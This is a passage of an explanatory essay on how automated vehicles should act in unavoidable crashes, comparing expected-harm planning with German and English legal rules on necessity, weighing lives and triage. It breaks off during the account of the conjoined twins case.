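# Emergency Decision Rules for Autonomous Systems under Different Legal Systems

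## When does an autonomous system need a rule for unavoidable harm?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver, within set conditions such as a mapped city or a range of weather. Companies already run such systems as driverless taxis in several American cities. Like any other vehicle, an automated one can reach a point where it cannot avoid hurting someone, and what it does then follows from a design that engineers finished months or years earlier. The emergency decision rule is the part of that design that determines what the system does when every available action may harm someone. A dilemma is a situation in which every available action endangers someone's life.

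Legal systems have long differed on whether a person may kill some people to save others, and on whether the number of lives may be considered at all. Their rules were developed for people who had to act on the spot. A manufacturer has to decide in advance for a whole fleet, and may sell the same car in countries whose laws conflict.

Suppose a driverless car with nobody inside rounds a bend on a country road at 80 km/h, and two people are standing in its lane 20 metres ahead. Hard braking would stop the car in about 31 metres, so if it stays in its lane, it will hit them at roughly 47 km/h. Oncoming traffic fills the lane to the left, and one person is walking on a footpath to the right. The car can brake in its lane or swerve onto the footpath.

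### How the car arrives at a path

Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) supply raw data many times a second. Perception software groups the data into objects and gives each one a position, a speed and a probable type, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. Prediction software then estimates several ways each object might move and the probability of each. A planner generates a set of trajectories (paths and speeds the vehicle could follow over the next few seconds), scores each one, and sends the best to the steering and brakes. The cycle starts again a fraction of a second later.

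The transport researcher Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, wrote the scoring step in a simple form:

$$f(X)=\sum_{x\in X} s(x)\,P(x\mid X)$$

X is the set of possible outcomes of one trajectory, x is a single outcome, P(x|X) is the probability of that outcome if the car takes the trajectory, and s(x) is its severity. The planner takes the trajectory with the lowest total, f. Goodall judged the probabilities to be the hardest part technically and the severity function the hardest part morally, because it turns death, injury and damage into comparable numbers. If s counts only deaths, f is the expected number of deaths for a trajectory, which is the sum of the probabilities of death for everyone it endangers.

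Suppose the two people on the country road stand so close together that the car hits both or neither, and that a swerving car loses less speed than one that brakes in a straight line.

| Trajectory | Chance of a collision | Chance of death for each person hit | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane (two people) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.64 |
| Swerve onto footpath (one walker) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

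A planner that minimises expected deaths swerves, while one that minimises the chance of hitting anybody brakes, because that chance is 0.8 if the car brakes and 0.9 if it swerves. An engineer might well pick the second objective because avoiding collisions sounds like the whole job. That choice determines who is in danger on this road, even if the engineer never thought about walkers on footpaths.

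The result also depends on how accurately the car detects people. Suppose the system is certain that one person is in the lane and assigns a probability q that the second shape is also a person. The expected deaths from braking are then 0.32 × (1 + q), and swerving is no longer the better option once q falls below about 0.41. That much uncertainty is realistic. Hölzer (2025), a doctoral researcher employed by Mercedes-Benz in driving ethics, notes in the technical critique *Enter Technico* that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status and cannot always tell how many people are present. Sensors detect small bodies less easily than large ones, and training data may contain too few examples of some groups, so a car can unintentionally protect adults better than children.

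Uncertainty also means that the planner rarely faces a simple choice between two outcomes. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* describes a choice made where several probability distributions overlap. In Goodall's example, a bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can go off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, meet the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one, or try to squeeze past on the right. If it tries to squeeze past and the bus driver corrects course, nobody is hurt, but that is unlikely, and otherwise the collision is worse than the head-on one. To choose among these options, somebody has to decide how much weight to give the small chance of no harm.

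Manufacturers tend to reject the idea that they program such choices. According to *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, they would say they program cars to be safe, for instance through responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules about the distances a car keeps around itself. Those rules don't explicitly cover unavoidable collisions, but the car would still, in the article's words, "behave in some way". If no code addresses dilemmas, the car's path depends on the planner's other terms, including minor ones for passenger comfort or lane-keeping that break a tie. A system trained on recordings of human drivers also has a rule, but it comes from the choice of recordings and training goal, which makes it harder to read.

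### The driver, the railway points and the tram

Lawyers discussed a case like the country road long before cars could be programmed. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can no longer stop in time but can still steer. People stand ahead, to the left and to the right, and none of them can get out of the way, so someone will die whichever course he takes. The driver turns and kills A. If he had not turned, others would have died instead. Kohler asked whether criminal law may punish this driver, and answered that it certainly may not. In posing the question, he did not compare how many people would die on each course.

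Hans Welzel, another German criminal lawyer, added the number of lives at stake to the problem with a case he described in 1951. A freight wagon breaks loose on a mountain line and runs down towards a station where a full passenger train is waiting. A railway official sees it coming and switches the points at the last moment, sending the wagon onto a siding, where it kills three workers who are unloading there, as he knew it would. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. Lawyers would call the three workers uninvolved persons because the original danger did not threaten them and they did not help to create it.

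The philosophical cases look almost the same but have a different purpose. The philosopher Philippa Foot published hers in a 1967 article about abortion. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track, with five men on it, onto another, with one. Foot compared this with a judge who could prevent a deadly riot by having an innocent man executed. Most people accept that the driver may steer towards the one man and that the judge may not have the innocent man killed, although each choice would sacrifice one life to save several. The doctrine of double effect explains the difference by intention, since the judge uses the death as a means and the driver only foresees it. Foot preferred the explanation that the duty not to harm, a negative duty, is stronger than the duty to help, a positive duty. The judge would breach a negative duty to fulfil a positive one. The driver will kill someone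 on either track, so he has two negative duties in conflict and may do the lesser harm.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, found a flaw in this account by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he kills nobody and merely fails to help the five. Foot's theory therefore implies that he should leave the switch alone, but Thomson, like most people who hear the case, thought he may turn the trolley. Hardly anyone thinks he may push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Thomson's "trolley problem" was the task of explaining why these two judgments differ. In 2008 she changed her mind about the first case and concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley.

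Both philosophers took the verdicts as given and looked for the principle behind them, rather than asking what to do. This is why Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, argues that Foot's tram is not strictly a moral dilemma and that Foot never meant it as one. Kohler and Welzel were asking how a court should treat one frightened individual after the event. None of the four directly provides a design rule for a fleet.

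The cases are still useful for identifying features that may matter, and the country road combines them awkwardly. The car resembles Foot's tram because it is the moving danger and will hit someone whether it brakes or swerves. But the walker on the footpath resembles Welzel's workers, who were safe until somebody switched the track. A lawyer who stresses the likeness to the tram will see a choice between two harms of the same kind, while one who stresses the likeness to the workers will see a safe person being put in danger.

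### Offence, justification and excuse

If a human driver swerved and killed the pedestrian, a criminal lawyer would analyse the killing in steps. The first step is the offence, which asks whether the conduct fits the legal definition of a crime. On its face it does, because the driver caused a death and foresaw it.

The next step is to look for a justification, a defence that makes the act lawful, such as self-defence. If there is none, the driver may still have an excuse, which spares them punishment but leaves the act unlawful. In many systems nobody may use force in self-defence against a justified act, and someone who helps with it does nothing wrong. The victim of an excused act, however, may resist it, and a helper who was under no pressure of their own may be punished. Because an excuse applies to a particular person in particular circumstances, it gives a designer no general permission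 to build the same conduct into a product.

Necessity is the legal defence that an otherwise criminal act was the only way to avert a greater or comparable harm. A hiker who breaks into a mountain hut to survive a blizzard relies on it, and few people would object. The driver similarly argues that causing one death was the only way to prevent two. Some legal systems treat necessity as a justification, others as an excuse, and some as either depending on the facts. Several hesitate to apply it to killing at all. The driver's defence depends largely on whether two deaths count as a greater harm than one. The ban on weighing lives, which is strongest in German law, forbids sacrificing any life because others are more numerous or more valuable.

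A conflict of duties arises when a person has two legal duties and can fulfil only one. A father whose two children are drowning in different parts of a lake must rescue both but can reach only one. The law can hardly condemn him for not saving the other. The driver's position is harder to classify. It can be described as a conflict between two duties not to kill, one owed to the pair in the lane and one to the walker, which makes it the same as Foot's tram case. It can also be described as a conflict between a duty to save the pair and a duty not to kill the walker, and most lawyers would then give priority to the duty not to kill.

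Which description fits depends partly on the distinction between acts and omissions. Criminal law generally forbids everyone to kill by a positive act, but it punishes failing to prevent a death only in people who had a duty to intervene, such as a lifeguard or a parent. A driver who stays in the lane might argue that the two deaths resulted from not swerving, but this argument is weak because the driver set the car in motion and is still operating it. It is even weaker for software, because the planner scores "brake in lane" and "swerve onto footpath" as two trajectories and has no option for doing nothing. A lawyer who wants to keep the distinction has to choose a baseline from outside the planner, such as the lane the car was already in.

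### What the crash record shows

Driverless fleets have now driven far enough to give some idea of how often any of this matters. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own comparison with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, it had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. An independent study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute, also found fewer crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The institute could not calculate rates for other fleets because their operators do not publish mileage. The Waymo figures also come from urban roads that the company has mapped in advance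 (Quartz, 2026), so they are a poor guide to country bends.

Waymo's 95% reduction means its cars had roughly 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If all three had been dilemmas, the rate would be one per 90 million miles. The true rate could be far lower, but it can't be determined from these data, because Waymo sorts its crashes by type (intersection, front-to-rear, pedestrian and so on) and no category shows whether the car had another path that would have endangered somebody else. The comparison also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo, so it would not count injuries caused when a driverless car avoided a collision by forcing two other vehicles into each other.

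The individual cases that drew public attention differ from the country road case. Westword, a Denver newspaper, counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo vehicles as of August 2026, none of them the Waymo's fault. In two, human drivers rear-ended empty Waymos, one of which was stopped in traffic. In the third, in Dallas, a car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). In a similar collision in San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, ran her over and then dragged her.

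In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block near a school in Santa Monica, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the child came out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The child's injuries were minor.

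None of these accounts mentions a second possible victim on another path. The closest case to a shift of harm from one party to another involved a human driver. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a test driver who reacted quickly to avoid what he thought was an imminent collision and, in doing so, contributed to a different one. Waymo presented this as the type of situation its technology can prevent.

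### Will the choice ever arise?

Some engineers go further and call the whole problem a myth. David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, said in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026) that, in theory, an autonomous car could not face an accident it was unable to prevent. The French motoring site added a sceptical "Vraiment ?" ("Really?") to its summary. The view has been around in the industry for years. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) attributed it to Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's research division X, who said that his team had encountered nothing close to a trolley problem.

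This argument has considerable merit. The car on the country road faces a dilemma because it took a blind bend too fast to stop within the distance it could see. At 60 km/h it would have needed about 17 metres to stop and would have halted in front of the two people, without endangering the walker. Philip Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the same point against the companies. He told Axios (*Driverless cars may need to drive more like humans*, 2023) that a reasonable driver in the Cruise vehicle's position would have slowed down as a precaution on seeing trouble in the next lane. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he applies the argument to the Santa Monica crash, saying that whether a collision was avoidable depends on how a careful driver would have approached that street, well before the last second. If good driving prevents dilemmas,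 then the fact that a car faces one may be evidence that it was driven badly.

Twohig's position does not hold in every case, though. Robotics researchers use the term "inevitable collision state" for a position from which every future trajectory ends in a crash. A careful planner avoids such states, but Goodall explains that it cannot always succeed, because nobody can guarantee how human drivers, pedestrians or wild animals will behave. A car boxed in at a red light, for example, can do nothing about a distracted lorry driver coming up behind. That was a thought experiment in 2014, but the more recent death in standing traffic closely resembled it. Responsibility-sensitive safety does not solve this problem, because it rules out collisions only if everyone follows the rules. Streetsblog USA's *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) reports that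 Waymo itself has a plan for the day one of its cars kills someone.

Unavoidable crashes with a real choice of victim are probably very rare, but their number would rise as fleets grow. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. If driverless cars covered all of those miles at Waymo's present rate of serious crashes, there would be about 33,000 serious crashes a year. Nobody knows what share would involve a choice between victims. If it were one in a thousand, the United States would see about thirty cases a year, all decided by software that its makers had fixed in advance.

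The other reply to Twohig gives the stronger reason for wanting an explicit rule, because it relies on ordinary driving rather than a far-fetched scenario. For example, the same car passes the same walker on the footpath while a motorcyclist approaches in the other lane. If the car moves 30 centimetres to the left, the walker is a little safer and the motorcyclist a little less so. Neither is likely to come to harm, but across a fleet's billions of such encounters, the setting for lane position determines how many walkers and how many motorcyclists die. As a World Economic Forum article (2018) put it, "Algorithms become policy". Hölzer makes the related point that the total number of crashes can fall while the remaining risk moves from people inside cars to people outside them.

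Hölzer proposes that cars should brake in a crash scenario rather than try to evade, at least until engineers can predict the results of evasion much better. A car that leaves the road may roll over, lose its grip or hit someone its sensors missed, whereas braking in lane adds few uncertainties. The rule makes sense on engineering grounds, but it still involves choosing whom to protect. On the country road, braking leaves the pair with 0.64 expected deaths and spares a walker who would otherwise have faced 0.45. A manufacturer that adopts the rule therefore favors the walker and would need to justify that choice legally to the families of the other two.

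## Why does German law forbid weighing lives?

German law forbids a driver to kill someone on a footpath to save two people in the road, or even twenty. A manufacturer's lawyer could therefore tell the families of people killed in the road that the alternative was illegal. Lawyers derive this rule from the criminal law of necessity and the constitution's guarantee of human dignity, rather than from a single provision. Its best-known statement comes from a case about hijacked aircraft.

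Germany's *Criminal Code* (1998) has two provisions on necessity. Section 34 justifies the act, making it lawful, while section 35 only excuses it.

### Section 34: necessity as a justification

A driver who swerves to save two strangers meets most of the conditions in section 34. There must be a present danger to life or another legal interest, such as liberty or property, and a car about to hit two people meets this condition. There must be no other way to avert the danger, so the defence fails if braking harder or swerving into an empty field would have worked. The driver must also act in order to avert the danger, but the person in danger can be anyone, including a stranger.

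The difficulty lies in the next condition, which requires that the interest the driver protects substantially outweigh the one the driver harms. Courts must consider the legal interests on each side and the degree of danger to them. The statute doesn't mention the number of people, so lawyers have had to decide whether two lives outweigh one. The prevailing view in Germany is that they do not, because each life has the highest value that the legal order recognises and a second life adds nothing to it. Differences between people don't count either, so a Nobel laureate does not outweigh a dying man of ninety.

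The usual weighing of interests applies when only one side involves a life. Section 34 would have justified Welzel's railway official if he had sent the runaway wagon into a flock of sheep, and it justifies a driver who wrecks a parked car to avoid hitting a child. In a more contentious early use of the idea, the Reichsgericht, then Germany's supreme court, accepted in 1927 that a doctor could lawfully end a pregnancy to save the woman's life or health. Parliament didn't write a general justification of necessity into the Code until decades later.

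Section 34 also requires that the act be an adequate means of averting the danger. Lawyers have used this requirement to exclude rescues that the legal order could not accept even if the interests saved outweighed those harmed. A standard example is a healthy person whose organs would save five patients. If five lives outweighed one, a surgeon could take the organs by force. Anyone who would allow the swerve because it saves more lives needs another reason to forbid taking the organs.

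The equal value of lives does not by itself explain why the driver has to spare the walker, because it also means that one life doesn't outweigh two. The driver has to spare the walker because killing is a crime unless the killer can justify it, and a tie between the two sides is not a justification. German lawyers add two reasons for putting the burden of justification on the person who swerves. The duty not to kill takes priority, and the walker's position is secure, while the people in the lane can only hope that somebody will divert the danger from them. Both reasons protect uninvolved people, and they become much weaker when everyone is already in danger.

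The country road example shows how much this differs from minimising expected deaths. If the car brakes, each of the two people in the lane has a 0.32 chance of dying. If it swerves, the walker has a 0.45 chance. Swerving looks better only because the planner adds the two smaller risks together, which gives 0.64. A lawyer who compares the three people one by one would tell the driver to brake, because the walker faces the largest risk.

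The comparison is less simple if the walker's risk of death is 0.01 and each of the other two faces a risk of 0.9. Section 34 refers expressly to the degree of danger, and people may sometimes impose small risks on bystanders to avert a grave one, as a father does when he speeds to hospital with a badly injured child. But the section sets no numerical limit on the risk to a bystander.

### Section 35 and the unwritten excuse

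Section 35 is narrower because the danger must threaten the life, limb or liberty of the person who acts, a relative or somebody else close to them. The *Criminal Code* counts parents, children, spouses, fiancés, siblings, some in-laws and foster families as relatives. The textbook case is the plank of Carneades, in which two shipwrecked men reach a plank that can carry only one of them, and one pushes the other off. The survivor has killed unlawfully, but a German court would not punish him.

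Suppose the driver of a full school bus faces an obstacle that would kill everyone on board. He swerves onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian. Section 35 excuses him because his own life was at stake. Suppose instead that he is driving a heavy lorry and is in no danger himself, but the same children are crossing the road ahead. If he swerves to save them and kills the pedestrian, section 35 does not apply unless one of the children is his own or close to him. The excuse depends on the pressure that people feel when they or their families are about to die, so the number of strangers saved is irrelevant.

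Even people who save themselves are not always excused. The excuse fails if the person could be expected to accept the danger, in particular because they caused it or because of a special legal relationship, such as a firefighter's. A motorist who took a blind bend too fast may well lose the excuse for having caused the danger, but the court can then reduce the sentence. For intentional homicide, the ordinary range of five to fifteen years becomes two years to eleven years and three months.

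Welzel's official saved a trainload of strangers, so he has no defence under either section. Most German scholars still think it would be wrong to punish him, and they recognize an unwritten excuse called supra-legal excusing necessity. It covers people who sacrifice a few lives to save many others and have no personal stake in the outcome. Their act is still unlawful, but the scholars argue that they do not deserve punishment, because the conflict was so extreme and the wrong so much smaller than in an ordinary killing.

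Courts first discussed this excuse in trials over the Nazi murder of psychiatric patients. In 1940 and 1941 the regime killed patients in six centres equipped with gas chambers, and required hospitals and asylums to report the people in their care. Doctors who had cooperated later told the courts that they had given up some patients to prevent the murder of all of them. Many of these accounts turned out to be lies. Between 1945 and 1949, German higher courts occasionally let a doctor go unpunished on personal grounds when judges could not rule out a genuine conflict. The Federal Court of Justice, the highest criminal court since 1950, has made no such decision.

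The excuse therefore exists mainly in textbooks, and its conditions are unclear. Nobody has settled how many lives count as "many". Some scholars would also deny the excuse to Welzel's official, because the three workers were safe until he switched the points, whereas the Nazi programme already threatened every patient in the asylums.

### The hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over the banking district of Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. Police evacuated the city centre. The man turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demands. With this incident and the attacks of September 11, 2001 in mind, the German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act, which took effect in January 2005. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances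 showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and if nothing else could avert the danger. The forces first had to monitor the aircraft and try to warn and redirect it. Only the defence minister or the minister's deputy could give the order to fire.

Six frequent flyers challenged the Act, arguing that it allowed the state to kill the victims of a crime. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared section 14(3) void. The Court started from the right to life, which parliament may limit by statute. But such a statute must respect human dignity, which no competing interest can outweigh because the constitution makes it inviolable. The Court had long held that the state violates dignity if it treats a person as a mere object.

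The Court then applied this rule to the passengers and crew of a hijacked aircraft. They cannot escape or influence what happens to them, and the hijackers are already treating them as objects. If the air force shoots the aircraft down, the state does the same, because it kills defenceless people to save others and decides for them whether they will live.

The Court described the passengers as people killed "as a means to save others". A philosopher might object that their deaths do not save anyone, since destroying the aircraft would work just as well if it were empty. In the terms of double effect, the state foresees their deaths but does not use them. The walker's death is also no use to the two people in the lane, because a swerve onto an empty footpath would save them too. The dignity argument therefore applies to the swerve only if treating someone as an object includes deliberately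 killing a defenceless person for the benefit of others, even when the death itself does not help them. The judgment supports this broader reading, and Lepsius, writing in the *German Law Journal*, likewise describes its core as a rule against deliberately causing the deaths of innocent people.

The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the argument, made by supporters of the Act, that the passengers were doomed anyway. It held that a life has the same protection however little of it remains, and that a minister on the ground could hardly ever know that the passengers were beyond rescue. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit told the judges that interceptors can get only so close to a suspect aircraft, and that the hijackers' aims usually remain speculation until the end. A cabin crew union added that messages passed from cabin to cockpit to ground are prone to error, and that the situation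 on board can change within seconds. The judges also considered that people on board might act in a way that made the shooting unnecessary. Passengers may have done so on the fourth aircraft hijacked on September 11, which crashed short of its target.

The Court also rejected other arguments for the Act. It called the idea that passengers consent to the risk when they board an "entirely preposterous fiction". It said that regarding them as part of the weapon meant no longer regarding them as human beings. The state had a duty to protect people on the ground, but could fulfil it only by constitutional means. The judges left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice themselves if an attack threatened to destroy the state, because the Act also covered ordinary crimes and accidents.

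The Court held that shooting down an aircraft with only attackers on board would not violate their dignity. The attackers chose to attack and can avert the shooting by turning away, so the state treats them as responsible people when it holds them to the consequences. The Court struck down section 14(3) even for those cases, because the federal parliament had no power to authorise the use of military weapons in this kind of emergency.

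The Federal Constitutional Court expressly did not decide whether a minister who gave the order anyway, or the pilot who carried it out, would be criminally liable. They might still rely on the unwritten excuse. Most criminal lawyers nevertheless treat the judgment as decisive for section 34. They reason that if parliament may not declare an act lawful in advance, a general defence cannot make it lawful either. That inference is reasonable, but the judgment concerns a statute that authorised the state to kill. A law that required cars to swerve into bystanders would be much closer to that statute than a driver's half-second decision would be.

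### Why a doctor may choose

If two patients who need a ventilator arrive at a hospital at the same time and only one ventilator is free, the doctor faces a conflict of duties, like a father who can save only one of his two drowning children. German courts have recognised this conflict as a defence since a Reichsgericht decision of 1890. The doctor may connect either patient and is not responsible for the death of the other, because nobody can be legally required to do the impossible.

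This defence requires only two duties of equal rank, so the doctor can act lawfully even though section 34 would fail because neither life outweighs the other. Most scholars regard it as a justification, partly because if the doctor were merely excused, the second patient's family could lawfully use force to make the doctor switch patients.

Criminal law leaves the doctor a wide choice between the two patients, but constitutional law is stricter about the criteria the state allows. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people with disabilities complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had done nothing to protect them if intensive care ran short. Hospitals were relying on guidelines from DIVI, the German association for intensive care and emergency medicine, which treated frailty and other illnesses as signs of a poor prognosis. Experts told the court that medical staff often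 misjudge disabled patients' quality of life and may do so without noticing.

The complaint succeeded. The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Order of the First Senate of 16 December 2021* that parliament had a duty to act. It repeated that dignity prohibits "any weighing of life against life", but added that parliament may still set criteria for distributing scarce treatment. A patient's chance of surviving the acute illness is an acceptable criterion because it concerns whether the treatment will work, not the worth of the patient's life. Long-term life expectancy is unacceptable because it would regularly disadvantage disabled patients and shift the aim from survival to maximizing years lived.

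A hospital that follows the permitted criterion will save more people. If one patient has an 80% chance of surviving with the ventilator and another has a 30% chance, and both will die without it, giving it to the first saves an average of eight patients in ten such cases instead of three. The doctor only compares one patient's chances with another's and doesn't add lives together. The order gives no clear answer when one patient needs the ventilator for three weeks and three others could each recover on it in one week, because preferring the three would mean counting lives.

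Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarises. Doctors had to choose between patients by their current, short-term probability of survival and could not consider disability, age or degree of frailty as such. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. The section applied only if a communicable disease had at least partly caused the shortage. It also banned ex-post triage, which means taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with better prospects.

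That last rule raised the problem of the railway points again. If switching off a ventilator is a positive act, the doctor kills one patient to save another, but if it is a failure to continue treatment, the doctor has two duties to treat and may choose between them. The classification can depend on trivial details. If a ventilator stopped every hour unless a nurse pressed a button, the same decision would be an omission. Opponents of withdrawal therefore rely more on the argument that a patient already on a ventilator has a secure position, like someone with a seat in a lifeboat, and that the family may have stopped looking for another hospital. Under British guidance during the pandemic, by contrast, there was no ethically significant difference between withholding treatment and withdrawing it.

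The doctors' union Marburger Bund supported a constitutional complaint against section 5c. A January 2024 post on Verfassungsblog (2025), a German forum for constitutional lawyers, argued that the ban on ex-post triage made the other rules irrelevant in practice. The argument is strong because, in a real shortage, most new patients compete with patients already in the beds, and two patients rarely arrive at the same time.

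On 23 September 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court declared section 5c void because it violated the freedom to practise an occupation, according to the official notice in the federal law gazette, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025). The Library of Congress explains that this freedom includes a doctor's choice of treatment and that only a valid statute can restrict it. The federal parliament had no power to regulate triage, which is a matter for the states. The Court therefore did not examine whether the survival criterion or the ban on withdrawal was compatible with the constitution. Two of the eight judges dissented.

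The ruling applies retroactively, so section 5c counts as never having been in force, but the duty to protect disabled patients remains. General criminal law again governs whether a doctor may withdraw a ventilator. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners urged the states to agree on uniform rules without delay. A contributor to Verfassungsblog complained that the Court had blamed "the legislator" for inaction in 2021 but decided four years later that this body had no power to legislate on the matter.

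The doctor's freedom to choose between two people who need help is of limited use to a driver. A paramedic who can reach only one of two crash victims has the same freedom, but the driver on the country road would have to kill somebody who needed no help.

### Those who would count lives

Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer at the University of Würzburg who sat on the federal Ethics Commission on automated driving in 2017, doubts that one life can outweigh any number of others. His doubt is hardest to dismiss when the numbers are extreme. If Welzel's wagon were heading for three hundred passengers and one worker stood on the siding, the official still could not lawfully save the passengers.

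Defenders of the ban can answer that saving three hundred people cannot make killing one lawful, which is different from claiming that one life outweighs three hundred. They can add that the unwritten excuse would keep the official out of prison. But that excuse is for people who sacrifice a few to save many, so it takes the number of lives into account. It is hard to explain why numbers should matter when a court decides whether to punish the act if they have no legal meaning when it decides whether the act was wrong.

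A narrower challenge concerns people who are already in danger together. In one standard case, twelve people are in a hot-air balloon that is losing height, and all will die unless two go overboard. Drawing lots would raise each person's chance of survival from zero to ten in twelve, or about 83%, so everyone would have good reason to agree to the draw beforehand. In another, two climbers hang from a rope that cannot hold them both, and the upper one cuts it. Nobody has to select a victim here, because the lower climber would die whatever the other did.

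Some German scholars would treat killing in such cases as lawful, and the argument is easier to make for the climbers than for the balloon. The argument matters mainly if a rescuer on the ledge above cuts the rope, since section 35 already excuses people who save themselves, such as the upper climber.

The majority replies by citing the 2006 judgment, which gives a person about to die the same protection as anyone else. That principle is difficult to reconcile with cutting the rope. But there is room for argument, because the judgment concerned killing by the state under a general statute. Much of the Court's reasoning also concerned facts that a minister could not know, whereas a rescuer who can see the rope fraying knows much more.

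On the road, "already in danger" can describe quite different situations. In the simplest one, the car is about to hit two people, and steering slightly would make it hit only one of them. That person is no worse off than before, so the driver has only prevented a death. This doesn't require weighing lives and is lawful even on the strict view.

In a harder case, five people are spread across the roadway. The car will kill three of them if it brakes in a straight line, and the other two if it also steers to the right. This is close to Kohler's driver of 1915. Those who would allow a driver to reduce the number of deaths among people who share a danger can say that all five were in the car's way, so the driver may take the path that kills two. Their opponents can reply that the two on the right would have lived if the driver had held the wheel still. The two sides disagree about how widely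 to draw the zone of danger, and the Code has no test for that. Lane markings may help on a motorway, where people in another lane can reasonably expect that a skidding car will not be steered at them, but they help less with a crowd on an open road.

The walker on the footpath is outside the zone under any of these views. If a human driver recognises the danger and has time to choose, German criminal law treats them roughly as follows.

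| What the driver does | Legal position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrecks a parked car to avoid killing someone | Lawful | Life substantially outweighs property under section 34 |
| Steers so that the car hits one person instead of that person and another | Lawful | Nobody is worse off |
| Brakes in lane and hits two people, sparing a walker on the footpath | Lawful as a choice between the paths | The driver has no duty to kill the walker |
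| Kills a walker to save the driver's own life or a close relative's | Unlawful but excused | Section 35, unless an exception applies, such as having caused the danger |
| Kills a walker to save many strangers | Unlawful, perhaps excused | The unwritten excuse, which the Federal Court of Justice has not adopted |
| Steers away from three people on the roadway and kills two others there | Unlawful on the strict view, lawful for some scholars | Dispute over shared danger |
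| Steers at an old person to spare a young one | Unlawful | Lives have equal value whatever a person's age |

A driver who brakes in lane can still face a charge of negligently killing the two people if the car could have stopped in time at a sensible speed. A manufacturer whose software took the bend too fast would face a similar accusation, even if the car then did what German law requires of a human driver.

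## Do English and American law allow killing one person to save several?

English judges forbid roughly the same killings as German judges, but England has no constitutional guarantee of dignity and no statute that defines necessity in general. The English rule comes from a few judgments, the best known of which is *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), where shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. American law started from similar cases but later moved away from them. The American Law Institute, which drafted the influential Model Penal Code, thought that a killing could be lawful if it saved more lives than it took, and some states have left room for that view.

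### The lifeboat and the threat

In July 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic, leaving four men in an open boat with almost no food. After nearly three weeks the captain, Thomas Dudley, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was already ill. The mate, Edwin Stephens, had agreed to it. The three survivors ate the body, and a passing ship rescued them four days later.

In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, the High Court held that two shipwrecked men committed murder when they killed and ate Parker, although the jury found that they would probably have died if they had not eaten him, and that he would probably have died before them. Francis Bacon had written that a shipwrecked man may push another off a plank to save himself, but Lord Coleridge, who gave the judgment, refused to follow him. "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" he asked. The men who stood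 to gain had decided that Parker must die, and they had picked the weakest person in the boat. Coleridge knew of no measure, whether strength or intellect, for comparing their lives with Parker's. He left any mercy to the Crown, which reduced the men's death sentences to six months in prison.

In *R v Dudley and Stephens*, three people lived because one was killed, but Lord Coleridge did not discuss the numbers. He objected to how the men chose their victim and to their self-interest in the choice. A driver who swerves into a pedestrian on the footpath to save two strangers in the lane gains nothing, so the objection about self-interest does not apply. But one can still ask why the pedestrian should die rather than the strangers.

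A German court would probably have excused Stephens under section 35, but perhaps not Dudley, who as captain owed special duties to his crew. English law has no such excuse for murder. In *Regina Respondent and Howe Appellant* (1987), usually called *Howe*, young men who had taken part in killings said they had feared violence from an older man if they refused. The House of Lords decided that duress, the defence of someone who commits a crime under threat, is not available for murder, whether the defendant kills or only helps. Lord Hailsham saw no relevant difference between a threat from a person and a danger from circumstances. An English driver who kills a pedestrian to save his own life therefore has no excuse if the charge is murder.

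### The conjoined twins

In August 2000 a Manchester hospital asked a judge for permission to separate newborn twins joined at the pelvis, whom the courts called Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so Jodie's heart pumped blood for both. If the twins stayed joined, Jodie's heart would fail within about three to six months and both would die. If the doctors separated them, Jodie could expect a fairly normal life, but Mary would die within minutes. The parents, devout Roman Catholics, would not agree to kill one daughter to save the other.

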